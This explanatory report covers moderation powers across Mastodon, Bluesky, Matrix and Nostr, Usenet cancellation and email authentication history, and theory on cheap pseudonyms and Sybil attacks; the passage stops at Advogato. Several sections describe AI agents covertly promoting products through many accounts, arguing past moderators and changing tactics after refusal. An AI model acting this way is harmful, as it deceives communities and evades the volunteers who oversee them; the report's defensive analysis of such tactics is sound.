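# Allowlisting and identifying AI agents in decentralized online communities

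## Accounts, servers and moderators in a decentralized network

A decentralized online community is a social network or chat system that no single company runs. On Facebook, one company stores every account and decides who may stay. Mastodon and Bluesky (short public posts), Nostr (mostly short posts), Lemmy (forums) and Matrix (group chat) divide that work among many independent parties. Anyone with some technical skill can set up a Mastodon server, also called an instance, with its own administrator, members and rules. Members of different servers can follow and answer each other because the servers exchange posts under a shared protocol, a published set of rules for exchanging data. Mastodon and Lemmy both use the ActivityPub protocol, which dates from 2018, and the network of servers that exchange posts through it is called the fediverse.

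*An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) found that 82% of the 21,146 Fediverse servers it studied had fewer than five active users. Volunteers, often short of time and money, do most of the moderation, according to *Safety as Public Infrastructure?*, FediDay's 2026 announcement of a conference panel on the subject.

A bot is an account whose posts or actions come from a program. Draupnir, a bot common on Matrix, deletes messages and bans users when a moderator types a command. An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that chooses its own steps and carries them out, including opening accounts and writing to people. Someone could tell an agent to find beekeeping forums and get people there talking about a new hive sensor, and let the agent decide how to do it. The operator is the person or organization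 that runs an automated account and is responsible for it. Asgard, a project that hosts Draupnir for communities without a machine of their own, is the operator of those bots. A room that accepts one needs to trust Asgard, because the bot can ban the room's members.

What anyone can do about an unwelcome bot depends on where a post can be stopped, and by whom.

### One post, two servers

Suppose Alice has an account on a Mastodon server at oak.example, and Ben follows her from another at elm.example. When Alice writes a post, her server saves it and sends it to elm.example in a message of the type "Create". According to Mastodon's technical documentation, the receiving server turns the message back into a post and saves it in its own database, and Ben reads that copy. Elm.example also receives Alice's profile, which includes a field called the bot flag. This field marks the account as a bot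 if its owner has chosen to declare it as one, and otherwise as a person's.

Alice's home server has the most control over her account, including whether she gets one. Mastodon makes newcomers confirm an email address and limits how many sign-ups can come from one IP address, though it warns administrators that dedicated spammers get past both. The moderators of oak.example can freeze her account, which locks her out but leaves her posts up. They can also limit it, so that on their server only her followers see her posts in the normal way. If they suspend it, her profile and posts disappear from public view immediately, and the server erases the data after 30 days unless a moderator reverses the suspension. Alice has 20 days to appeal. A suspension by her home server also affects other servers, because it marks her profile as suspended and moderators elsewhere cannot remove that mark.

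Moderators at elm.example can limit or suspend Alice only on their own server, and her account still works everywhere else. If problems keep coming from oak.example, they can reject all images and other files from that server, limit all its current and future accounts, or suspend the server entirely. Suspending a server is called defederation, which means that one server refuses to exchange posts with another. It removes every follow between the two servers, and lifting the suspension later does not restore them.

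Defederation can isolate a server from most of the network, but it doesn't shut the server down. In November 2026 the FBI seized the domain of a server that ran Mastodon software and hosted explicit and potentially illegal content. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, reported in its *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) that 92.6% of the services it monitors already blocked the domain. The server had long been cut off from most of the fediverse, but it kept running until the FBI stepped in.

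Administrators can use shared denylists instead of finding every bad server themselves. A denylist, or blocklist, names the parties to refuse and admits everyone else. IFTAS publishes one called Do Not Interact, and Mastodon lets administrators import such a file and remove entries before applying it. An allowlist names the parties to admit and refuses everyone else until somebody approves them. Mastodon's "limited federation mode" is an allowlist of servers. Allowlists are harder on small, honest servers that nobody has heard of, because a new server needs someone to vouch for it before it can connect, whereas a denylist admits it until it misbehaves.

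Neither list necessarily stops anyone from reading a server's public posts. Unless the administrator changes a setting, people on a blocked server can still view them.

Mastodon's *Dealing with unwanted content* describes the tools Ben has himself. He can filter out posts containing certain words, mute Alice without her knowing, block her, or hide everything from oak.example. Mastodon says that hiding a server also removes all his followers there. When he blocks Alice, his server sends hers a request to hide his profile from her, but her server might not comply. He can also report her to the moderators of elm.example and choose to have the report forwarded to oak.example, where it arrives in his server's name rather than his own.

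If the administrator of oak.example acts on the forwarded report, a single suspension stops the account across the network. If the administrator doesn't respond, or is the person running the bots, every other server has to deal with them separately.

### The same powers on other protocols

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which splits the work of a Mastodon server among several services. A personal data server stores Alice's posts and manages her identity. A relay collects new posts from many such servers into one stream. A service called an "app view" uses that stream to build feeds and count likes, and the app on Ben's phone displays the result. Separate services called labelers publish signed labels, such as "spam", about accounts or posts.

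In *AT Moderation Architecture*, Bluesky protocol engineer Bryan Newbold explains that each part of the network can stop something different. The personal data server can suspend a whole account but cannot take down a single post. The relay can stop passing on one account's posts or disconnect an entire personal data server. The app view can withhold a post or an account from every app that depends on it. A labeler can only add a label, and the app then hides, blurs or shows the post according to the app's settings. For spam, Newbold describes escalating responses. A little unwanted promotion gets a label, a larger amount gets the account suspended, a flood calls for action at the relay, and a personal data server devoted to abuse may be disconnected.

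Bluesky gives two reasons for separating moderation from hosting. Users can move their accounts from one personal data server to another, so a takedown on one server might not last, and people who are good at hosting data are not always good at judging conduct. On Mastodon, each server handles both jobs. Bluesky's separation is less complete in practice than in design, however. FediDay's organizers pointed out in 2026 that critical moderation functions still depended on infrastructure that Bluesky runs.

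Matrix assigns authority room by room. Every home server with a member in a room keeps its own copy of the conversation, and the servers synchronize their copies. Each account has a power level in the room, a number that determines what it can do. According to *Rooms & Events*, a guide on Matrix's website, posting takes level 0, deleting someone else's message usually takes 50, and changing the room's address usually takes 100. If a server administrator edits the local copy to give himself level 100, the other servers reject the change. However, if a member on his server already holds level 100, he can use that member's account to promote himself. The room's moderators are therefore the people who police it, and their accounts may be on different servers.

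Moderators can kick a member, who may then rejoin a public room, or ban the account permanently. They can also block whole servers or admit only listed ones, using the feature described in *Server Access Control Lists (ACLs) for rooms*, part of Matrix's specification. A ban applies to an account, though, so a banned person can return with a new one. If that person poses as a newcomer, the new account is a sockpuppet, an extra account whose owner hides that they control it. According to *Community Moderation*, a handbook by Matrix volunteers Balaam, Dustin, Piper and colleagues, many communities ban sockpuppets as soon as they identify them, but the handbook offers no method for identifying them.

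Another weakness of moderation bots on Matrix is that they can delete a message only after it has arrived. *Matrix v1.18 release* (2026) addressed this in March 2026 by adding policy servers to the stable specification. A room can now name a policy server, and the other servers submit each message to it before sending it on. If the policy server does not sign the message, nobody receives it.

Nostr goes furthest in the other direction and has no sign-up. A user's program generates a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one for signing posts and a public one that serves as the user's identity. The program sends each signed post to several relays, which are simple servers that store posts. Unlike relays on the AT Protocol, they do not gather posts from other servers. Ben's program requests Alice's posts from the relays on its list and checks the signatures.

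A Nostr relay can refuse a post. The protocol's base specification, *NIP-01*, includes sample refusals for users who are banned, who post too fast, or whose computers have not done enough work on a puzzle to earn the right to post. A relay may also require payment or an email address. In *nostr*, the original description of the protocol, its pseudonymous developer, fiatjaf, maintains that a ban by one relay has no effect on users, because they can publish through other relays and keep their identity and followers. This slightly overstates the case, since fiatjaf also concedes that two people with no relay in common cannot reach each other. The design is meant to keep users from depending on a single operator, and fiatjaf complained that Mastodon subjects them to "the despotism of a single person". It also means that nobody can remove a spammer from the whole network. *Navigating Decentralized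 Online Social Networks* (2025) found no universal means of enforcement on networks of this type, and reported that some Nostr relays had begun to charge small fees, mainly to keep fake accounts out.

*Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) treats control over identity as one of the main ways protocols distribute power. On Mastodon and Bluesky, a server normally holds the keys and the user logs in with a password. On Nostr, the user holds the private key, and losing it means losing the account. The table compares the four designs.

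| | ActivityPub (Mastodon) | AT Protocol (Bluesky) | Matrix | Nostr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the account | Home server | Personal data server; the user can move | Home server | The user, with a private key |
| Who can close it | Home server | Personal data server | Home server | Nobody |
| Who else can stop its posts | Each receiving server, for its own members | Relay, app view, and apps that act on labels | Room moderators and the room's policy server | Each relay, for itself |
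| What the reader controls | Filters, mutes, blocks, hiding a server | Choice of app and of extra labelers | Which rooms to join, whether to accept invitations | Choice of app and relays |

### Four questions about an account

All of these people have some power to refuse an account, but knowing when to use it is harder. Asking "is it a bot?" is a poor guide because it combines four separate questions: whether the account is automated, who is responsible for it, whether it is one of many under the same control, and whether it behaves well.

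A Mastodon account that posts train delays might carry the bot flag, which shows only that the account is automated. Its profile might also name the operator, a student who answers her email. She could still run forty other accounts that pose as unconnected commuters and repeat whatever the first one posts. Or she could run only the one account and have it reply with an advertisement to anyone who mentions a railway. Running many accounts isn't necessarily bad, since nobody would mind forty openly related accounts, one for each station.

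Moderators mostly use the tools above to freeze, limit, ban and label accounts for what they have done. Evidence that one party controls many accounts is more indirect. For example, Mastodon suggests that an administrator who sees a burst of suspicious sign-ups check whether their different email domains all use the same mail server. This may reveal a single party behind the accounts, but that party could be a person working by hand rather than an AI agent.

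A cryptographic signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a post, but not whether a human wrote it or how many other keys the signer holds. *NostrAgent* (2026), a design for AI agents that act through Nostr relays under an operator, includes a threat analysis that rates the remaining risk of forged or altered messages as low because of signatures. In most of the analysis, the largest remaining risk is disclosure. Anyone can check an agent's backing through attestations, the signed statements that parties make about one another, so outsiders can also piece together the network of its connections.

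AI agents make all four questions harder to answer from the outside. Older bots mostly followed a script and were recognizable by their repeated links, identical wording and bursts of sign-ups. An agent can read a server's rules before it applies, write a plausible paragraph about why it wants to join, converse with a doubtful moderator, and change tactics after a refusal. Balaam and colleagues describe spam as low-effort content, often automatic, and advise moderators simply to delete it and ban the sender. They contrast this "janitorial" work with "custodial" work, in which trusted moderators weigh complaints about real members. Handling an agent that argues its case politely looks like custodial work and takes up a volunteer's evening, while the agent's operator can send the next application at very little expense.

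## Usenet and email from 1994: cancellations, blocklists and sender authentication

Volunteers were deleting automated posts from Usenet more than twenty years before Mastodon appeared. Usenet, which went into service in 1980, was a decentralized, worldwide set of discussion forums called newsgroups. Universities, companies and internet providers each ran a news server, and the servers copied posts to one another until every server that carried a newsgroup held the same messages. Nobody owned the whole network, and only the provider that had opened an account could close that account.

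On April 12, 1994, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two lawyers in Arizona, advertised on Usenet that they would do the paperwork for the "green card lottery" for a fee. The lottery is a US government program that lets a limited number of foreigners live and work in the country. According to travelinlibrarian.info's *Throwback Thursday* (2025), the lawyers sent the advertisement to at least 5,500 newsgroups with a script by a programmer known only as "Jason". The campaign cost Canter nothing beyond his $30 monthly connection fee, according to a New York Times report from the following week, quoted in Greenspun's *30th anniversary of spam?* (2024).

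Usenet already let people send one message to several newsgroups by cross-posting it. A cross-posted message carries the names of all its groups, so a server stores it once and most reading programs show it once. Canter and Siegel posted separate copies instead, so someone who followed thirty newsgroups could see the advertisement thirty times.

The internet provider Netcom closed Canter's account. In a notice reproduced in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, the company said that it had warned him before, and that he planned to keep advertising and to sell the same service to others. But closing an account only helps until the customer finds another provider, and it doesn't remove copies of posts already on other servers.

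### Counting copies

To remove those copies, volunteers used cancel messages. A cancel message is an instruction to delete one post, identified by a unique code. It travels between servers as posts do, and each server that honors it deletes its copy of the post. Usenet's rules allowed only the author and the local administrator to cancel a post, but servers checked this only by comparing the sender's name on the two messages, and anyone could type in any name. When Canter and Siegel posted a second wave in June 1994, a program run by Arnt Gulbrandsen began cancelling it within minutes.

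A program of this kind, a cancelbot, is also a bot, and a dangerous one, since it could just as easily erase posts that its operator disliked. Usenet tolerated a small number of cancellers because they stuck to an agreed rule. Lewis (1998), in *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines*, sets out that rule, which rests on a formula by Seth Breidbart. For each copy of a message, take the number of newsgroups it went to and find the square root. The sum of these square roots is the Breidbart index:

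BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here k is the number of copies, and n₁ is the number of newsgroups that received the first copy. Four copies that each went to nine newsgroups score 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12. Thirty-six separate postings, one to each newsgroup, reach the same number of groups but score 36. Volunteers could cancel a message once its index reached 20 within 45 days, so they could cancel the thirty-six postings but not the four cross-posted copies. A single cross-posted message would need to go to 400 newsgroups to score 20, which Usenet software did not allow. The green card advertisement was posted as thousands of separate copies and scored in the thousands.

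The volunteers ignored what a message said and counted a charity appeal the same as a fraud, so they did not have to judge anyone's opinions. They also did not need to know who had posted it. The Jargon File's *Breidbart Index* explains that the score could accumulate over many authors. An advertiser therefore could not keep the score down by spreading the copies over fifty accounts. "Make Money Fast", a pyramid scheme that countless people reposted, had passed 20 so long ago that cancellers removed it on sight.

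They did have to decide which posts were copies of each other. Lewis counted as copies any posts that differed only by small changes for each newsgroup, and any that advertised the same service. A search for the repeated text was enough to find posts made by a 1990s script. In principle, Lewis's definition also covers an AI agent's fifty differently worded recommendations of the same hive sensor, but somebody has to notice that they belong together.

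Each server could also choose whether to honor cancel messages. Volunteers stamped theirs with the name of an imaginary site, "cyberspam", so that an administrator who objected could refuse them all with one setting. In 1998 Lewis, the cancellers' spokesman, complained in Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs* that more and more sites were turning cancellation off while still counting on the volunteers to remove spam before it reached them. On April 3 the group stopped cancelling for "an indefinite period" to make providers do their own filtering. It recommended NoCeM, a system in which volunteers publish lists of spam they have identified and each server decides whether to act on them. Bluesky's labeling system divides the work in much the same way.

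### The Usenet Death Penalty

If a provider ignored complaints about its customers, the volunteers could impose a harsher measure, the Usenet Death Penalty, and cancel every post from that provider, spam or not. Like defederation on Mastodon, this punished innocent users along with guilty ones. The volunteers intended it to, so that the provider's own customers would demand a solution.

On Friday, August 1, 1997, a coalition of administrators imposed the "death penalty" on the dial-up accounts of UUNET, which called itself the world's largest internet provider. They announced that all traffic from these sources would be "canceled until further notice", as CNN's *Spamming leads to UUNET 'death penalty'* (1997) reported. In a press release on August 5, UUNET (1997) called the action illegal and promised to involve the police. It also said that, to fight spam, it would add technology to trace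 the source of a message, stop relaying strangers' email, and refuse newsgroup posts from anyone whose identity it couldn't authenticate. Its single-user dial-up customers could not post through its news servers until it had a system for authenticating individual users.

UUNET also said that more than 99% of its spam investigations involved a reseller, a smaller company that bought connections from UUNET and dealt with the customer. A complaint had to pass through two companies before it reached the person responsible.

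The coalition lifted the penalty within a week, citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam. It is hard to say how much of the decrease UUNET caused. In *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997), the group's spokesman, Dennis McClain-Furmansky, attributed it to the company's measures, but also to restraint by its users, filtering elsewhere, and spammers moving to other providers.

After that, providers often acted on a threat alone. Netcom acted in February 1998, before the volunteers had cancelled anything. Its vice president for marketing told reporters that it had 500,000 customers and that a good portion of them used Usenet, according to Internet News' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998). In January 2000 the provider Excite@Home cut its spam to about a tenth of the previous week's level, according to early estimates in The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty*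 (2000).

These were all large companies that could lose their reputations and paying customers. A provider that made its living from spammers would have had less reason to give in. The penalty also depended on other servers' cooperation, and some of the largest did not cooperate. Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* reports that America Online and EarthLink did not honor cancel messages. Their members would therefore have gone on seeing Excite@Home's posts. Some administrators tried an allowlist instead. Usenet II, which began in 1998, exchanged posts only among sites that followed its rules, but it never replaced the original Usenet.

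### Blocklists for email

Email is also decentralized, since anyone can run a mail server and any server can try to deliver a message to any other. But email has no equivalent of the public cancel message, and because messages are private, nobody can count copies across the network as Usenet's volunteers did. The receiving server has to accept or reject a message when it arrives, with little information about the sender. It does have the IP address of the connecting machine, which is difficult to fake because the two machines must exchange replies.

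DNS blocklists let thousands of servers share information about IP addresses. They use the Domain Name System (DNS), which normally turns a name such as elm.example into a numerical address. ZyTrax's *DNSBL (DNS Black List)* and Levine's *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010) describe the procedure. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message. The receiving server reverses the four numbers, adds the blocklist's own name, and looks up the result, 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com, in DNS. If the address is not on the list, the lookup finds no entry. If it is, the lookup returns a code, usually 127.0.0.2, and a second record can give the reason for the listing. The server can then refuse the message and quote that reason to the sender, or weigh the listing with other evidence against the message.

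A lookup takes a fraction of a second, and each administrator chooses which lists to trust. The weakness is that many people often share one IP address. In October 1997, Robert Laughlin of the provider DataXchange protested in *to control spam let's break the net?* that another administrator had blocked a range of DataXchange's addresses after receiving one unwanted email. Most of the provider's customers sent their mail through machines in that range, so the block affected them too.

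Spammers also stopped using their own addresses. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton report that on a typical day in June 2004, one blocklist contained 1.2 million open web proxies and 1.4 million open proxies of another type. These were misconfigured machines through which strangers could pass traffic. Viruses gave spammers control of still more machines. At one large British provider, the MyDoom virus infected one customer in 85. Most owners of these machines did not know that their computers were sending spam.

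### Proving which domain sent a message

For most of email's history, a sender could put any address in the "From" line. Three methods now tie a message to a domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

The first is the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). The owner of the domain oak.example publishes in the DNS a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server takes the domain from the return address, looks up the list, and checks whether the connecting machine's address is on it. The owner can ask receiving servers to refuse mail from any other machine or to treat it with suspicion. Mori, Takahashi and colleagues point out in *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* that SPF fails when someone forwards mail, because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list.

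DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) instead has the sending server sign the message with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key in the DNS. The receiving server uses that key to check the signature and confirm that the signed parts are unchanged. The signature remains valid after forwarding unless a server along the way alters the text, for instance by adding a mailing list's footer.

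Neither SPF nor DKIM protects the From line that people read. SPF checks a return address that most mail programs hide, and a valid DKIM signature may belong to an unrelated domain. A message could pass both checks for crook.example while showing the reader an address at bank.example. DMARC, described in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), requires the domain in the From line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner of bank.example can publish a preference for how receivers should handle messages that fail, and can ask for reports about them.

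This makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but a spammer can still buy a domain and set up all three methods correctly. Spammers began doing this almost immediately. In 2004 the email security company CipherTrust found 34% more spam than legitimate email passing SPF checks, as Route Fifty's *E-mail sender authentication* (2004) reported. That figure describes a small group of early adopters, since only about 5% of the two million messages in the survey came from domains with valid authentication records, according to LinuxSecurity. Bortzmeyer (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, called the study "very weak" and found few SPF records among the spam in his own mailbox.

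Mori and colleagues had much better data in 2011. They found that 37% of 66,356 domains on a blocklist of spamming domains published SPF records, compared with 58% of the 500 most popular websites. Some of the spamming domains listed every IPv4 address as a permitted sender, so mail from any hijacked computer would pass the check.

Of the four questions about an account, authentication helps answer only who is responsible, and it identifies only the domain. If anyone can write oak.example in the From line, a receiving server can infer very little about the next message from the domain's past conduct. Once the server can verify the domain, it can keep a record of how much spam has come from it and use that record to assess the domain's reputation. eWeek predicted in September 2004 that companies would need to rely more on senders' reputations because spammers were authenticating too.

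Reputation systems put newcomers at a disadvantage, though. Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, cites CipherTrust's finding that about 50 million familiar IP addresses sent roughly 70% of all email. The other 30% came from addresses the company had never seen, and more than 95% of that mail was malicious. A receiver who distrusts every unfamiliar address will usually be right, but will also distrust honest people with new servers. Economists had already studied this penalty on newcomers as a consequence of identities being easy to create.

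### Paying for each message with computation

Another proposal, in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992), would have made the sender's identity unimportant by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email. Dwork and Naor suggested this after one of them returned from a short vacation to 241 messages. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. It would depend on the message, the time and the recipient, so a sender could not reuse a solution, and solving a thousand puzzles would take about a thousand times as long as solving one. Friends could exempt each other, and approved bulk senders could pay a central authority for a shortcut.

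Adam Back devised a version without the authority in 1997, before he knew of the earlier work. His method, described in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002), uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The sender makes a token by combining the recipient's address, the date and a number, and keeps changing the number until the token's hash begins with the required number of zeros. Getting 20 zeros takes about a million attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. The recipient can check the result with one calculation, and keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can reuse one. Some Nostr relays require similar work before they accept a post.

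Laurie and Clayton used the spammer's finances to calculate how hard the puzzle would have to be. A computer for sending spam cost about $1 a day to run, including its purchase price, and they assumed that its owner would want to earn another $1 a day from it. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email and might do so again if spam became scarcer. At that price, the computer would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. To hold it to that number, each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds (the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by 2,000).

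Then they considered spammers who use other people's computers. They aimed to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, or 250 million spam messages a day worldwide. If spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, each machine would have to be limited to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles.

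Many people send more email than average, often all at once. Laurie and Clayton used a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider to calculate that the 43-second puzzle would obstruct 5% of legitimate users during their busiest hours, and the 346-second puzzle 13%. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email could not work, because spammers had access to too much of the computing power that everyone would use to solve the puzzles.

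Back agreed with some of this. In an email of May 2004, *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*, he argued for requiring proof of work only when a sender writes to a new recipient. He presumed, without figures, that most email passes between people who already correspond, so senders could then manage a harder puzzle. He admitted that online shops, which constantly write to new customers, were a problem for the whole approach. Laurie (2004), replying under the same title, accepted that such a scheme might change the calculations but thought it would bring "lots of complications".

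Liu's fuller reply, in 2007, was to combine puzzles with reputation. Newcomers and recent spammers would get a hard puzzle and everyone else an easy one. In Liu's simulation, the average spam message took its sender about 349 seconds of computation and the average legitimate message about 52. Almost a minute per email is still a lot for an honest sender. The simulation also assumed a filter that recognizes 99% of spam, which would make puzzles much less necessary.

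A less demanding kind of delay, greylisting, did catch on, and the company whose mail Mori and colleagues studied used it. A greylisting server temporarily refuses mail from any sender it has not seen before. Ordinary mail servers try again later, but spammers mostly did not, because retrying thousands of messages was impractical. Greylisting worked only for that reason, since a sender that retries gets through.

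### Who can still run a mail server

The combined defenses worked fairly well for people reading their email. Laurie and Clayton estimated that in mid-2004 the average user was sent about 80 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones a day. The best commercial filters let through about six spam messages for every hundred legitimate ones, which would leave that user with about three a day. These filters combined many signals, including blocklists, the sender's history and the content of the message.

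The same defenses became obstacles for people running small mail servers. The security company Abusix publishes a "policy" blocklist of addresses that, in its judgment, should not deliver mail directly to other servers. It scans all IPv4 addresses and requires, among other things, that each have a proper DNS name. A hobbyist on a home connection can therefore be listed before sending any mail. Abusix wants such people to send their mail through their internet provider or a mailbox company. This helps catch newly hijacked machines, but it also makes an independent server depend on a larger company.

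In February 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced rules for bulk senders. Anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users has to set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep spam reports below 0.3% of messages. Google asks less of smaller senders, but they still need SPF or DKIM and a properly registered address. A competent volunteer can manage these steps. Earning a good reputation may be harder, because a server with a dozen users sends too little mail for anyone to judge it by. These obstacles don't show how many small operators have given up.

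The rules show how much power the largest mailbox companies have gained. Usenet's volunteers had to persuade thousands of administrators to honor their cancellations, and America Online could refuse. Today a business has to accept Gmail's conditions if it wants to reach its customers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, moved DMARC onto its standards track in May 2026, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) announced. By then Google and Yahoo had required bulk senders to use DMARC for more than two years.

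## What theory says about cheap identities, 2001 to 2010

Distrusting newcomers, as email servers do, makes sense wherever people can discard a name with a bad reputation and take a new one for free. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much a community loses through this distrust and asked whether any set of customs could avoid the loss.

They had in mind real cases, such as a woman who joined an online chat group and told its members about an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win their sympathy. When the group found her out, she moved on to others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. After a different hoax, a support group of about 400 parents of premature babies began checking whether members really had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

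### A game with disposable names

In Friedman and Resnick's game, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round a fixed share of the players, α, leaves, and the same number of new players arrive. Anyone can look up the past moves made under a name, but a new name has no record.

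If names are permanent, a simple custom deters cheating. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except anyone who broke the custom in the previous round. A cheater then gains one extra point now but loses two in the next round. Players don't know when they will leave, so cheating lowers their expected score as long as turnover is fairly low.

The custom fails once players can freely replace their names. A cheater comes back under a new name, and the others welcome the apparent newcomer. In theory, players could prevent this by agreeing to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. But then a single mistake or troublemaker would end all cooperation, and in a large community someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

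A sturdier custom lets veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A newcomer who accepts this becomes a veteran in the next round, while someone who cheats and changes names becomes a newcomer again. If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), veterans need to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time to make cheating and starting over unprofitable. This lowers the community's average payoff by α/(2 − α), or about 5%.

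Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no other stable custom does noticeably better than letting veterans take from newcomers. Veterans must be better off than newcomers by enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting over. Taking from newcomers creates that gap with the least waste, because the veteran gains one of the two points the newcomer loses.

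Online traders already had similar customs. People who swapped cards for the game Magic expected a trader without a reputation to send a card first and hope for one in return.

A waiting period is a type of dues too, but it burdens the newcomer without benefiting anyone else, and Friedman and Resnick called slow registration "clearly wasteful". It is also weak against an operator, who can register a hundred accounts in an afternoon and let them all age together. Friedman and Resnick's game doesn't cover this case because each player uses one name at a time.

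### Fees and single identifiers

An entry fee avoids the waste, since somebody receives the money, but people differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick gave an example in which money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Players stay for ten rounds on average, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 points. A fee that hurts a rich player as much as losing one point hurts a poor player as much as losing 100, so the poor player stays away. The best available fee often excludes some poor players and still fails to deter the richest cheats.

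A server could instead take a deposit and keep it only if the member misbehaves. Friedman and Resnick preferred plain fees because a deposit requires a central authority to judge misbehavior, which many internet users would distrust. On a Mastodon server, the administrator already fills that role.

They favored an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community or group of communities, and they explained it with a paper analogy. Alice types her new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The issuer checks that she has not had a pseudonym before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter. Alice then shows the letter to the community. The issuer knows that she has a pseudonym but not which one. Blind signatures, a cryptographic technique, do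 the same for digital keys.

People could still join under ordinary names, but nobody would have reason to trust them. In the model, this arrangement restores full cooperation without mistreating newcomers or shutting out the poor. The personhood credentials that researchers proposed in the 2020s use the same idea.

This scheme has weaknesses that the model leaves out. A person could collect several identifiers by using other people's real identities. Friedman and Resnick expected, but did not prove, that most people would be very reluctant to lend theirs. The identifier limits how many accounts one party has, but it doesn't show who writes the posts, since its owner can hand the account to an AI agent. The issuer also has to decide how widely each identifier applies. One that covers the whole internet makes a bad reputation hard to escape, but it would also connect someone's comments in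 an Alcoholics Anonymous group with everything else they do online.

The scheme also needs an issuer that can tell people apart. Ford and Strauss suggested in 2008 that communities do this at "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online persona.

### Why a test cannot count people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher Douceur showed how little a network can do without such an issuer. A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain influence over a system by controlling many identities that appear independent. Douceur was concerned with networks that protect a file by storing copies on several strangers' computers. The copies offer no protection if one person controls all of those computers.

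In his model, participants know each other only through the messages they exchange. They can use cryptography, so nobody can forge anyone else's signature, but anyone can create any number of keys and present each as a separate participant. Nostr is close to this. In most ways the model favors the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can jam the network.

A participant can test whether two newcomers are different parties only by giving them a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit, storing a large file, or replying within a few seconds. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest newcomer, so a party with r times that newcomer's resources can pass as r newcomers.

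Even this limit holds only if everybody takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise one computer can solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for random pieces of the file to check that each identity still has it. But honest members would then have to give up most of their disk space for as long as they belonged.

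Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a community of 300 admits anyone whom five members vouch for. An attacker who gets five accounts past the test can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one weak computer can satisfy five members under one name, then a different five under the next, until he has 60 names. Fediverse servers later built chains of guarantees for one another, which face the same risk.

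Douceur concluded that a network without an identification authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if its participants have nearly equal resources, all test each other at the same time, and require more participants to vouch for each new identity than there are attackers. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

For Douceur's purposes, an authority has to know which identities belong to the same party. A Mastodon administrator decides who gets an account, but if she sees only an email address and a paragraph of text, she doesn't know this and is in the same position as any other tester. She can get some help from outside authorities. A limit on sign-ups from one IP address, for example, relies on the organizations that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that this kind of protection can disappear when somebody changes the underlying system. His example was a plan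 to add privacy features to IPv6, the newer version of internet addresses, which would have weakened a storage network that identified computers by their addresses.

Some invented figures illustrate this for a small server, oak.example. Suppose the slowest device among its honest applicants is an old phone that needs ten minutes to solve a sign-up puzzle. An operator rents a machine 200 times as fast for $2 an hour. An AI agent can write an application for 2 cents, and a volunteer moderator takes five minutes to read one.

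| Requirement | Cost to one honest newcomer | Cost of 200 fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 10 minutes of computing | 33 cents, in 10 minutes |
| Written application | 10 minutes of writing | $4 for the operator, and almost 17 hours of reading for the moderators |
| 30-day wait | 30 days | 30 days, since all 200 can wait at once |
| $5 fee | $5 | $1,000 |

If applicants can take the puzzle whenever they like, the operator can keep the machine for a full hour and get 1,200 accounts for $2. Hijacked computers caused the same problem for proof of work in email. Of the four requirements, only the fee costs the operator much. But a company selling a hive sensor might consider $1,000 a reasonable advertising expense, while $5 could turn away a teenager with no bank card.

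### Counting links to honest members

Some researchers turned to other people's trust, a resource that an attacker cannot rent so easily. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had already designed a method for deciding which cryptographic keys to trust based on how their owners vouch for each other. Levien then built Advogato, a website for free software developers, around a related method. It opened in November 1999.

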